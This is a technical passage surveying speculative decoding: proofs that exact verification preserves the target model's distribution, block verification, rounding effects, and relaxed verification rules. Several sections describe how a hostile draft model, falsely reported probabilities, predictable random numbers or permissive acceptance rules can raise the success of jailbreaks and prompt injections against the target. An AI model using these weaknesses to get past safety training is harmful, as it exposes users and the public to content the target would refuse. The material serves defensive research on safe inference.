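The end-of-sequence marker is itself a token, so the result covers finished texts.

The single-token proof assumes that the token under test is a plain sample from $q$. This assumption still holds when the draft model writes all $k$ tokens before the verifier checks any of them. Accepting the earlier tokens doesn't change the distribution of the later ones, because the decision on each token depends only on that token, the prefix and its own random number. Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, treat this as a separate lemma, the only place in their proof where the order of the draws matters. They verified the whole argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. They also proved exactness for eight published speculative decoders, five of which had claimed it without proof.

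### Checking a block jointly

*Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exact verifier doesn't have to work token by token. The usual procedure checks each token without considering the ones after it, and so needlessly discards good drafts.

Their example has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. At every position, the target model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, while the draft model gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. The usual verifier always accepts a drafted B and accepts a drafted A half the time, so it accepts 10/9 tokens on average from a two-token draft. Both models give the sequence AB a probability of 2/9, because the draft model's excess probability for A at the first position cancels its shortage for B at the second. The usual verifier still rejects the A in a drafted AB half the time.

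Block verification keeps every AB and compensates by keeping AA only a quarter of the time. Averaged over the draft's second token, a first A still survives with probability $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, as before. The verifier now accepts 11/9 tokens on average. An ideal verifier with access to the probabilities of all possible blocks would accept 12/9, but a real one has next-token probabilities only along the path the draft model sampled.

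The general procedure carries a running weight along the draft. It starts at $w_0=1$ and follows

$$w_i=\min\Big(1,\;w_{i-1}\,\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\Big).$$

A token that the draft model overproduces lowers the weight, and one that it underproduces can raise it again, up to 1. The weight $w_i$ turns out to be the probability that the first $i$ drafted tokens all survive. To get there, the verifier tests each initial stretch of the draft in turn. For $i<k$, the first $i$ tokens pass with probability

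$$\frac{S_i}{S_i+1-w_i},\qquad S_i=\sum_u\max\big(w_i\,p(u\mid x_{\le i})-q(u\mid x_{\le i}),\,0\big),$$

and the full draft passes with probability $w_k$. The verifier keeps the longest stretch that passes, even if a shorter one failed, and draws the next token in proportion to $\max(w_i p-q,0)$. For AA the weights are 1/2 and 1/4. The sum $S_1$ is zero, so a lone A never passes, and if the pair fails as well the decoder replaces the first token with B.

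Sun and colleagues prove that the output of block verification still follows $p$, and that no other exact verifier that fits into the same drafting loop produces more tokens on average. With Google's PaLM 2 models and drafts of eight tokens, block verification yielded 7 to 10 per cent more tokens per pass of the large model and ran 5 to 8 per cent faster.

They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for exactness. Suppose the target model extends the tokens that the verifier keeps, plus the replacement, to a total of $k+1$ tokens. The verifier is exact if and only if these $k+1$ tokens always follow the target distribution. This constrains the distribution of the whole block, not the individual decisions. Checking tokens independently is one way to satisfy the condition, but a verifier may also accept a token because of what comes after it, as block verification does with the A in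 AB. "Jointly" refers only to probabilities here. Neither verifier examines what the block means, and a harmful block appears as often with either verifier as with the target model alone.

### Hostile drafts and harmful targets

The proof holds for any draft distribution $q$. Sadalski and colleagues state in their assumptions that the draft need not resemble the target, may give zero probability to tokens that the target uses, and may put all its probability on one token. Suppose an adversarial draft model always proposes C. The verifier accepts C with probability 0.2. After a rejection, it samples A or B from the residual distribution in the ratio 5 to 3, so the output distribution is again $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$.

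The only harm such a draft can do is slow the decoder down. Every pass of the large model yields at least one token, so it never needs more sequential passes than ordinary decoding. Even crude drafts can help. Leviathan and colleagues used a bigram model, a table of which word follows which, as the draft for an 11-billion-parameter translation model. The verifier accepted about a fifth of the drafted tokens, enough for a 1.25-fold speed-up.

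By the same argument, a safer draft model does not make the output safer. If the draft model refuses every dangerous request and the target refuses 80 per cent of them, the verifier rejects the surplus refusals and the recovery rule replaces them with compliance. *SafeSpec* (2026), which adds a safety mechanism to speculative decoding, notes that speculative inference "provides no intrinsic safety guarantees". It describes jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, as shifting the model's probabilities towards harmful continuations. If a jailbreak raises $p(H)$ from one in a million to one in two, exact verification produces harmful text half the time. A later section discusses how large $p(H)$ is for real models.

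### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds for any draft distribution, even one chosen adversarially, provided that the $q$ in the acceptance rule is the distribution the token was sampled from. Suppose another party runs the draft model, always sends C, and reports $q=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, a copy of the target's probabilities. Every ratio $p/q$ is then 1, so the verifier accepts every token and the output is C with probability 1. No recovery rule can correct this, because the verifier never rejects.

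One remedy is for the trusted side to do the sampling itself from whatever distribution the other party reports. The other is to ignore the reported probabilities and treat each proposal as certain, setting $q(x)=1$ for the token it receives. The verifier then keeps $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and otherwise draws from $p$ with $x$ removed. This is exact however $x$ is chosen, but the verifier accepts fewer proposals. With an honest draft in the three-token example, the acceptance rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.29.

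The verifier's random numbers must also be independent of the drafts. If the hostile party can predict them, even the second remedy fails. The hostile party can propose C whenever the number is low enough for C to pass, which happens a fifth of the time, and propose A otherwise. The verifier sometimes replaces a rejected A with C, so C appears 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as it should.

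Both models need the same vocabulary, since $p(x)/q(x)$ is meaningless if token 5,000 is a different word in each. The speculative decoder that Chordiya (2026) built in *Lossless but Not Free* checks for this, because some plausible pairs of models don't match. For example, TinyLlama, a small model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, cannot draft for Llama 3.1, which has 128,256. Computing the residual also requires the probability of every token, so an interface that returns only the most likely few is not enough.

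Errors in the software around the rule can also change the output distribution. Servers usually process several conversations in one batch, and the verifier accepts a different number of tokens in each, so the program must realign the positions and the stored intermediate results. Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, found published implementations that failed to do so despite competitive reported speeds. One continued "The weather today is" with "not" repeated over and over. Another misaligned its stored results and drew the extra token from the draft model instead of the target. ROUGE, a standard score for overlap with a reference text, can miss such failures. Sadalski and colleagues add that their proof covers an idealised loop, not arbitrary stopping rules. It would not cover a program that ended the reply whenever the draft model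 proposed to stop, without waiting for the verifier.

The obvious way to detect a fault is to test the output distribution directly. Chordiya compared about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding with as many from the target model alone, at temperature 1, where the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. A chi-squared test on token frequencies showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.976). *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses exact speculative decoding as a control for an automated judge of text quality. The theorem rules out a true difference, so if the judge finds a gap between speculative and ordinary samples, but not between two sets of ordinary samples, that is a sign of a bug. Chen and colleagues relied on benchmarks. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, solved 47.0 per cent of programming problems with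 speculative sampling and 45.1 per cent without.

These checks can catch a broken recovery rule that affects ordinary text, but they can't confirm that a rare harm remains rare. Chordiya's comparison used 100 prompts, and a bug that raised the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand would most likely have produced no harmful replies in that sample. For rare events, assurance comes from the proof and from reading the code.

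### Rounding errors

The remaining premise, exact arithmetic, fails on every real computer. Computers store probabilities with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Scoring five drafted tokens in one pass uses a different order from scoring them one at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore claim exactness only "within hardware numerics". On one of Chordiya's set-ups, which stored the model in compressed form, scoring tokens together instead of one at a time was enough to change the model's raw scores by up to about 0.1, even without speculation.

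The effect is most visible in greedy decoding (temperature zero), where the model always writes its most likely token. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error swaps their ranking, and the rest of the text can then differ. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) measured how often this happens in Orthrus, a system its developers describe as strictly lossless, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafts several tokens at once and verifies them itself. They ran 1,190 prompts at three levels of numerical precision and counted the outputs that matched ordinary greedy decoding token for token.

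| Number format | Approximate significant digits | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 to 3 | 45% |
| FP16 | 3 to 4 | 87% |
| FP32 | 7 | 100% |

A second model, which the researchers trained themselves, gave almost the same figures. In BF16, the match rate was 88 per cent in English grammar correction, where there is usually one right answer, and 12 per cent in English story writing, where many continuations are about equally good. Scores on standard tasks showed no systematic decline. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports match rates of 90 to 96 per cent in BF16 for a different family of decoders.

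These figures make the problem look larger than it is. At temperature zero, swapping two tied tokens moves all the probability from one to the other, a total variation distance of 1 at that position. When sampling at temperature 1, the same error might change a probability from 0.501 to 0.499. Rounding also affects ordinary decoding, so the target distribution is itself only defined up to rounding. After Zhang and colleagues repaired the batch decoders, only 90.8 to 97.3 per cent of outputs were identical to those from unbatched decoding, but batching without speculation also changed outputs.

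*SpecPilot* (2026), an automated search for faster decoders, accepts departures from ordinary decoding only where the competing tokens are nearly tied. Where its standard speculative decoder first departed from ordinary decoding, the log-probabilities of the two tokens differed by at most 0.232 nats. A system that verifies with a low-precision copy of the target model can change tokens that are not close to tied. Requiring identical outputs would therefore reject sound decoders, and comparing task scores instead would accept faulty ones.

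In the worst case, rounding would make the bound on harm useless. If every raw score may be off by 0.1, a token's probability can change by a factor of up to $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Compounded over 69 tokens, that factor would raise a one-in-a-million probability to near certainty. This would require errors that favour the harmful continuation at every step. There is no evident reason to expect that pattern from rounding, but assuming it doesn't occur is an empirical assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem.

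### A safety test at temperature zero

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a badly behaved draft model can affect safety on a real server. The tests used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, with three pairs of models: a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with a 1-billion draft, a 3-billion Qwen 2.5 with a 1.5-billion draft, and a 1.5-billion Qwen 2.5 with a 0.5-billion draft. The 953 prompts comprised 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions that probe social bias, 50 that invite common misconceptions, and 485 control questions on general knowledge and science. Kadadekar ran each prompt through the target model alone and through the speculative decoder. Pattern-matching classifiers scored the answers, and in the core experiment a language model that was not told which decoder had produced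 them also scored them.

The core experiment has 16,783 samples, and further runs add 48,072. A configuration passed on a task if the rates with and without speculation were statistically equivalent to within 3 percentage points and Cohen's $h$, a measure of the difference between two proportions, was below 0.1.

Under the exact rule, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.66 per cent) were byte-identical to the target model's own. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding. Ten of them changed their safety label. The refusal rates on AdvBench were 79, 97 and 98 per cent for the three pairs, with or without speculation, so the Llama target's failure to refuse about a fifth of the harmful requests carried over unchanged. Across all tasks, 25 of 27 comparisons passed the equivalence test. In the other two, both on control questions, both rates were 100 per cent, and the test does not work at that value.

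In the strongest test, Kadadekar trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model to prefer the worse answer in each of 12,800 pairs, by flipping the labels in data from a public harmlessness dataset. On its own, the retrained model refused 2 per cent of harmful requests, down from 93 per cent. When it served as the draft, all 4,006 outputs were still byte-identical to those produced with the ordinary draft. The outputs were also identical when the ordinary draft was compressed to 4 bits.

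This comparison is between two speculative runs, so it shows that the choice of draft did not influence the text. The 90.66 per cent figure measures agreement with the target model running alone. A perfect match between the two speculative runs is a little surprising given that figure. Different drafts cause rejections at different places, which changes how the server groups tokens in each pass, so one might expect a few near-ties to flip. The outputs would also match perfectly if the server had kept using the old draft by mistake. Comparing the two runs' acceptance rates, which ought to differ, would be a useful check.

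Another arm used typical acceptance, a relaxed rule based on a threshold test. The safety label changed for only two to four of the 953 prompts per pair, in no consistent direction. This is weak evidence about relaxed rules in general because, as Kadadekar explains, at temperature zero both rules come close to requiring that the drafted token be the target's first choice. The next section covers relaxed rules when the model samples.

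Switching from FP16 to BF16 altered far more text than speculation did. In the paper's detailed results, 36 to 53 per cent of outputs were unchanged, but the abstract gives that range as the share that changed. No safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points. In a final run, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model paired with an 8-billion-parameter draft model refused 83.9 per cent of harmful requests over 700 attempts. Kadadekar did not run the large model alone, so there is no baseline for that rate.

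The study acknowledges its narrow scope: one server program, two model families, single-turn conversations, and no decoders that draft a tree of alternatives. It set the cutoff of 0.1 after the data had been seen, although the largest value for refusals, 0.024, would pass any reasonable cutoff. For each pair, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points, so the matching texts are stronger evidence than the matching rates. An equivalence margin of 3 points, like a total variation bound of 0.03, cannot rule out a large increase in a rare harm.

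Temperature zero is the most important restriction because it hides the main error in the three-token example. When the target puts all its probability on one token, sampling from the residual after a rejection gives the same token as sampling from $p$. A server that wrongly samples from $p$ after a rejection would therefore pass this test with identical text, but would produce too many of the tokens the draft model favours once a user raised the temperature. Detecting this error requires repeating the experiment with a hostile draft at a positive temperature, which Kadadekar leaves open.

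## Relaxed verification: how far the output can move from the verifier's

Exact verification accepts a drafted token with probability at most $1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, which limits its speed. Many systems exceed this limit by accepting drafts that the exact rule would reject. The output then no longer follows $p$, and how far it can move from $p$ depends on the rule. Some relaxed rules cap the change at every token, while others leave the choice of token entirely to the draft model wherever a test passes.

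### Acceptance errors and recovery errors

Recall the output formula for an acceptance rule $a$ and a recovery rule $R$:

$$\pi(x)=q(x)\,a(x)+(1-\bar a)\,R(x),\qquad \bar a=\sum_u q(u)\,a(u).$$

Write $a^*$ and $R^*$ for the exact acceptance rule and the residual distribution, which give $\pi=p$, and let $\delta=a-a^*$ be the change in the acceptance probability. Subtracting the exact version of the formula from the relaxed one gives

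$$\pi(x)-p(x)=q(x)\,\delta(x)-\Big(\sum_u q(u)\,\delta(u)\Big)R^*(x)+(1-\bar a)\big(R(x)-R^*(x)\big).$$

The first term is the probability that extra acceptances add to $x$. The second is what the residual no longer supplies, because there are fewer rejections. The third is the error in the replacement tokens. Taking absolute values, summing over the vocabulary and halving gives the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove:

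$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,p)\le\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\,|\delta(x)|}_{\text{acceptance mismatch}}+\underbrace{(1-\bar a)\,\mathrm{TV}(R,R^*)}_{\text{recovery mismatch}}.$$

Both parts appear in the earlier three-token example, with $p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=(0.2,0.3,0.5)$. Suppose the verifier keeps a drafted C with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, and after a rejection draws from $p$ instead of the residual, which contains only A. Half of all drafts are C, so the acceptance mismatch is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2. One draft in ten is rejected, and $p$ is at distance 0.5 from the residual, so the recovery mismatch is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The output is $(0.25,0.33,0.42)$, whose distance from $p$ is 0.25, the sum of the two mismatches.

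The bound can also be very loose, because the two errors may cancel. In this example, making one attempt at classical rejection sampling and drawing from $p$ if it rejects gives acceptance and recovery mismatches of 0.3 each, yet the output follows $p$ exactly.

### Which rules cap the change

The table lists the main relaxed rules and the limit each places on a single token's distribution. "Residual" means the positive part of the difference from $q$, rescaled to sum to 1.

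| Rule | Probability of accepting a drafted $x$ | After a rejection | Limit at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative tolerance | $\min(1,\,p/(\ell q))$, with $\ell<1$ | residual of $p$ | $\pi(x)\le p(x)/\ell$ |
| Additive tolerance | $\min(1,\,p/q+\varepsilon)$ | residual of $p$ | total variation of $\varepsilon$ |
| Fixed mixture | $\min(1,\,wp/q+1-w)$ | residual of the mixture | total variation of $1-w$ |
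| Typical acceptance | 1 if $p(x)$ is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | varies | none for tokens above the threshold |
| Fuzzy acceptance | 1 if the divergence between $p$ and $q$ is at most $\tau$, otherwise 0 | draw from $p$ | total variation of $\sqrt{\tau/2}$, if the divergence is KL |
| Speculative cascade | $\min(1,\,s/q)$ for a substitute distribution $s$ | residual of $s$ | the distance of $s$ from $p$ |
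| KL budget | $\min(1,\,s/q)$, where $s$ is $p$ with the drafted token boosted | usually the residual of $s$ | a limit on the boosted distribution |
| Learned judge | 1 if the judge approves, otherwise $\min(1,\,p/q)$ | residual of $p$ | none |

Only multiplicative tolerance, which Leviathan and colleagues call lenience, directly caps every token's probability in proportion to its target probability $p$. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the resulting output distribution. Tokens that the draft underproduces end up with a probability between the draft's $q$ and the target's $p$, and no other token exceeds $p/\ell$. Suppose the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and the draft gives it 0.6. With $\ell=0.5$, "Sure" appears at most twice as often as it would under the target. An additive tolerance of 0.1 keeps at least a tenth of the drafted "Sure"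 tokens however low their target probability, so the probability rises to 0.061, or 61 times the target's. A mixture with 90 per cent weight on the target raises it to 0.0609. The additive rule and the mixture both stay within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the target, but that bound is of little use against a rare harm.

The multiplicative cap is a max-divergence bound, so it compounds with each token. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance under the verifier, then with $\ell=0.5$ the upper bound on its probability reaches 100 per cent after 20 tokens.

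The cap also preserves ordinary output quality. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* tested the parts of lenience separately on programming problems, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 target and a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. A version that kept the cap on overproduced tokens, but otherwise mixed the two models, solved about 76 per cent of the problems. Versions without the cap solved between 50 and 66 per cent. The uncapped versions were faster, but the slowest accepted only slightly more tokens per pass than the capped one (5.95 against 5.59), and its solve rate was ten percentage points lower.

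Typical acceptance, which comes from the Medusa decoder, accepts a drafted token if its probability under the target exceeds $\min(\varepsilon_0,\delta_0e^{-H})$. Here $H$ is the entropy of the target distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, and common settings are $\varepsilon_0=0.1$ and $\delta_0=0.09$. Unlike additive tolerance, this rule blocks drafted tokens to which the target gives very low probability. But it accepts every drafted token above the threshold, so if the target gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the draft model always proposes it, the token becomes certain. With ten such tokens in a row, the decoder may produce in every reply a text that the target would produce once in ten billion replies. The next section takes up this problem.

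Easy benchmarks can hide this distortion. Cutting off unlikely tokens by itself often improves a model's answers, so *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compared threshold rules with the target model sampled under the same cut-off. For a speculative cascade, the gap was 0.38 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 6.67 on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. In EAGLE-3, which drafts a tree of alternatives, typical acceptance scored 27.9 per cent on a multilingual test, compared with 36.7 per cent for the matched baseline.

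Fuzzy acceptance makes one decision for each position by comparing the two distributions. If they are close enough, the decoder keeps whatever token the draft model proposes, and if not, it samples from the target. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as a divergence of the target from the draft, averaged over the target's probabilities. Suppose the target gives a harmful opening a probability of one in a million and the draft gives it 1 per cent, with no other difference between them. The KL in this direction is only 0.01 nats, so the test may well pass, and the harmful opening then becomes 10,000 times as likely. The earlier limit on harm needs the KL in the opposite direction.

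Zhang and colleagues present speculative cascades as exact verification against a substitute distribution, while *Revisiting Lossy Verification* treats them as a threshold test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, describe a variant that fits both accounts. The verifier accepts every drafted token in a trusted set of the target's top choices and compares all others with a scaled-down copy of $p$. Tokens outside the set never become more likely than under $p$, but there is no useful limit on how much more likely tokens inside it can become.

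Wang, Xu and colleagues class two further methods, mentored decoding and CACTUS, as rules with a divergence budget, which boost the drafted token while bounding the distance from $p$. If the budget limits the KL of the actual output from the target, the limits add up over the text as described earlier. But if a rule computes a separate boost for each token the draft model might propose, limiting the divergence of each boosted distribution doesn't limit the divergence of the output. Suppose the target refuses with probability 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 1,000 compliant openings, while the draft model never refuses and spreads its probability evenly over the same openings. Boosting any one opening from 0.0001 to the draft's 0.001 gives a distribution with a KL of only 0.0014 nats from the target. With a budget of that size, the verifier accepts every draft, and the refusal rate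 falls from 90 per cent to zero.

A learned judge also puts no limit on how far the output can move from the verifier's, and its training data determine which tokens it accepts. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification*, the decoder solved 77 per cent of programming problems with a judge trained mostly on mathematics and 58 per cent with one trained mostly on code, which accepted more tokens.

### What an avoided rejection costs

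Relaxed rules differ in where they put the error, but the total has a fixed price. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, prove that for any acceptance rule at least as permissive as the exact one,

$$\Pr(\text{reject})+\min_R\mathrm{TV}(\pi,p)=\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The argument involves only the tokens that the draft overproduces, those with $q(x)>p(x)$. For each of them, the verifier rejects probability $q(1-a)$ and accepts an excess of $qa-p$. These add up to $q-p$, and the sum of $q-p$ over all such tokens is $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. A recovery rule can only add probability, so it cannot remove the excess. At best, it can put replacements where there is still a shortage, as the ordinary residual distribution does.

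In the three-token example, the rejection rate and the distance add up to 0.3. The exact rule has a rejection rate of 0.3 and a distance of 0. Lenience with $\ell=0.5$ rejects a tenth of drafts and has a distance of 0.2, and accepting everything has a distance of 0.3. Wang, Kasa and colleagues (2026) show in *DIVERSED* that fixed mixtures also have a total of exactly $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. With weight $w$ on the target, the rejection rate is $w\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ and the distance is $(1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. They also train a small network to choose $w$ from the context, rewarding it for successful task outcomes and accepted tokens. The network learns where relaxation harms the task, but it learns about refusals only if the reward covers them.

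Resampling from $p$ after a rejection leaves the output further from the verifier's distribution than it needs to be for the same rejection rate. Yin and colleagues compared this resampling with an optimal recovery rule on 200 prompts, using a 70-million-parameter draft model and a 2.8-billion-parameter target. Judges preferred the optimal rule's answers in 52.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the tolerance and the judge.

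The line gives the size of the error but not which tokens it affects. Suppose the target gives a harmless token C a probability of 0.2 and a harmful token D a probability of 0.01, and the draft overproduces each by 0.2. A rule that lets through 0.1 of the excess on C leaves D at 0.01, while a rule that lets through the same amount on D raises it to 0.11. Both rules reject equally often, and their outputs are the same total variation distance from the target.

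For draft models that always propose their most likely token, *When Is a Draft Accepted?* calculates the smallest KL divergence between target and draft, at a fixed prefix, at which a rejection becomes possible. This value is called the *certificate*, and below it the verifier always accepts. If the verifier accepts only the target's most likely token, the closest draft that can be rejected gives the target's top two tokens equal probability. When the target's probabilities for those tokens are 0.6 and 0.3, the certificate is 0.05 nats. Accepting any token within a margin $t$ of the top one raises the certificate to at least about $t^2/2$, but no rule that checks a single drafted token against a threshold can have a certificate above $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

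The paper computed certificates for Qwen3 models over 500 conversations. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, strict matching had a certificate below 0.006 nats at 5 per cent of positions. The corresponding figure under typical acceptance was 0.375 nats. This improves speed, because even a poor draft passes. However, a certificate guarantees only acceptance, not closeness to $p$. Suppose the target gives "Sorry" 0.7 and "Sure" 0.3, and the draft reverses these probabilities. The KL is then 0.34 nats. The threshold at that position is about 0.05, so typical acceptance accepts "Sure" every time, whereas the target, always taking its first choice, would have chosen "Sorry" and refused.

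Relaxed verification often speeds up decoding less than it appears to. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested five relaxed rules on twelve pairs of models and six benchmarks. At the loosest settings, the decoders accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass as exact verification, but their answers were 1.54 times as long, so they needed 10 per cent more passes of the target model on average, although the median fell by 7 per cent. In detailed traces of one target model, tokens that only the relaxed rule would accept had a median target probability between 0.01 and 0.09 for four of the five rules. Tokens that exact verification would also accept had medians of 0.78 to 0.93. The benchmarks did not cover safety, but a longer text also has more positions at which the decoder can diverge from the target model.

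### Why refusals depend on the first tokens

Adding up total variation over a long reply soon gives a useless limit, as the earlier table showed. Zhang and colleagues prove a finer one, which weights each position by how much it matters. Suppose the decoder has written a prefix and now writes $x$ at position $t$, and the target model writes everything after that. Let $\mu_t(x)$ be the chance that the finished text is harmful. The *sensitivity* $I_t$ of the position is the gap between the largest and the smallest value of $\mu_t(x)$ over all possible tokens. Then

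$$|\pi(H)-p(H)|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_t\cdot I_t\big],$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the distance between the decoder's and the target's next-token distributions after that prefix. The same bound holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct.

The proof uses a process in which the decoder generates the first $s$ tokens and the target model generates the rest. The chance of harm is $p(H)$ when $s=0$ and $\pi(H)$ when $s=T$. Increasing $s$ from $t-1$ to $t$ changes the distribution of only one token, by $\mathrm{TV}_t$, which changes the chance of harm by at most $\mathrm{TV}_t\cdot I_t$. Summing these changes over $t$ gives the bound.

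If a 200-token reply has a deviation of 0.05 at every position, the unweighted sum of the deviations is 10, which sets no limit. If the sensitivities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 at the first three positions and 0.001 afterwards, the weighted sum is 0.075. Checking only those first three tokens exactly would reduce the weighted sum to 0.01.

Refusals plausibly fit this pattern, because the target model will usually finish a refusal once a reply has begun "Sorry, I can't", and will usually comply after "Sure, here is". A mathematical solution, by contrast, can go wrong at any step. Zhang and colleagues estimated the sensitivities by taking the target's top candidates at a position, using the target to complete the text several times from each, and comparing the average scores. Sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens for attacks on the model and spread more evenly for mathematics and programming.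 The relaxed decoders also deviated most at the start, so for attacks both factors were largest there.

These estimates probably understate the sensitivity of later positions, because the definition covers every token in the vocabulary but the measurement covers only the target's top candidates. In the traces of Wang, Xu and colleagues, the tokens that only a relaxed rule would accept had an average rank between 37 and 234 for four of the five rules. For example, a relaxed verifier might accept "However" after a refusal, even though the word may be too unlikely under the target to be included in the estimate.

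### Six relaxed rules under attack

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how much of the target's resistance to attack remains under relaxed verification. They tested an additive tolerance, fuzzy acceptance, a speculative cascade and three rules designed for greedy decoding (BiLD, FLy and MARS). BiLD accepts tokens whose target probability is above a threshold, FLy relaxes the check according to the target's uncertainty, and MARS accepts the target's most likely token, or the second most likely if the two are nearly tied. In the main experiments, a Qwen3 model with 0.6B parameters drafted for one with 8B, and a 1B Llama 3.2 model drafted for an 8B Llama 3.1.

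The attacks were 200 jailbreak prompts from four public collections and 200 prompt injections, in which text supplied to the model contains instructions that conflict with its task. HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) measured ordinary ability. To compare different kinds of score, the study used *performance retention*:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{score of the decoder}-\text{score of the draft model}}{\text{score of the target model}-\text{score of the draft model}}.$$

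A retention of 1 means the decoder does as well as the target model alone, and 0 means it does no better than the draft. For attacks, the score is the share that fail. The averages below cover all six rules at a range of settings.

| Benchmark | Qwen3, relaxed | Qwen3, exact | Llama 3, relaxed | Llama 3, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Prompt injections | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
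| HumanEval | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Even at a retention of 0.78, many more attacks succeed. Jailbreaks succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time against the Qwen3 target and 80.5 per cent against its draft, so they succeeded about 26 per cent of the time on average against the relaxed decoders. For Llama 3 the rate rose from 8.5 to about 34 per cent. Errors on GSM8K rose much less, from 7 to about 10 per cent for Qwen3 and from 18 to about 21 per cent for Llama 3, so an engineer who tuned the verifier on mathematics alone would see little sign of a problem. As the verifiers became more permissive, ability on these tasks often held up until they accepted about 70 per cent of drafts, but resistance to attacks often began to fall at about 30 per cent.

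For Qwen3 on GSM8K, decoding ran 1.82 times as fast as the target alone with relaxed verification and 1.81 times as fast with exact verification. On jailbreak prompts, relaxation raised the speed-up from 1.05 to 1.54. The draft model tends to comply where the target refuses, so an exact verifier rejects much of what the draft model proposes. Much of the extra speed on these prompts therefore probably comes from accepting text that the target would not have written.

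The rules differed widely in how much of the target's resistance to jailbreaks they kept. MARS kept 99% of Qwen3's and 82% of Llama 3's, while the speculative cascade kept 57% and 65%. These results are compatible with Kadadekar's null result for typical acceptance at temperature zero, a rule not tested here. Typical acceptance came close to requiring the target's first choice in that setting, but the rules tested here can accept other tokens even at temperature zero.

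The exact decoder should have a retention of 1 everywhere, so its column shows the measurement noise. For Llama 3, a retention of 0.91 on jailbreaks means a net loss of about 15 refusals in 200 prompts. Rounding may explain some of this loss, but it rarely changed a safety label in Kadadekar's tests. Errors by the language model that judged the attacks, or faults in batched decoding, could explain the rest. Relaxation still lowers retention on jailbreaks by about 0.23 for each pair when the baseline is the exact decoder instead of the target alone.

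### Exact checking for the first tokens only

If the danger lies in the opening, a decoder can apply the exact rule there and the relaxed rule afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this method SecureSD. In its general form it mixes the two rules at each position:

$$a_t^{\eta}=(1-\eta_t)\,a_t^*+\eta_t\,a_t,\qquad R_t^{\eta}=(1-\eta_t)\,R_t^*+\eta_t\,R_t.$$

Changing both rules together reduces both kinds of mismatch, and the deviation from the target falls almost in proportion to $\eta_t$. Gradual schedules for $\eta_t$ worked about as well as a sudden switch but slowed the decoder. The default is therefore $\eta_t=0$ for the first $L$ tokens of the reply and 1 after that. The token count does not restart with each round of drafting.

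Converting the reported retentions gives these success rates for the jailbreaks:

| Decoder | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Relaxed rules, average | 25.8% | 34.3% |
| Relaxed after one exact token | 6.9% | 30.9% |
| Relaxed after four exact tokens | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Exact verification throughout | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| Target model alone | 10.5% | 8.5% |

Qwen3 needs one exact token to restore the target's level of resistance and Llama 3 needs about four. Checking eight adds almost nothing for either model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the deviation, which fades after the first few positions for Qwen3 and more slowly for Llama 3. The wording of the refusals may also play a part, since a reply that opens with "I" can still either refuse or comply. The partly relaxed decoders appear safer than the fully exact one. Nothing in the method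 would explain this, so differences of five or even seven points in this table are best read as noise, but the gap between 34 and 8 per cent is much larger.

Four exact tokens lowered the average speed-up on jailbreaks by less than 0.01, and scores on mathematics and programming hardly changed. The benefit of one exact token for Qwen3 was about the same at temperatures from 0 to 1. Results were less consistent with larger targets. One exact token raised retention on jailbreaks from 0.73 to 0.97 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 0.57 to 0.69 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model.

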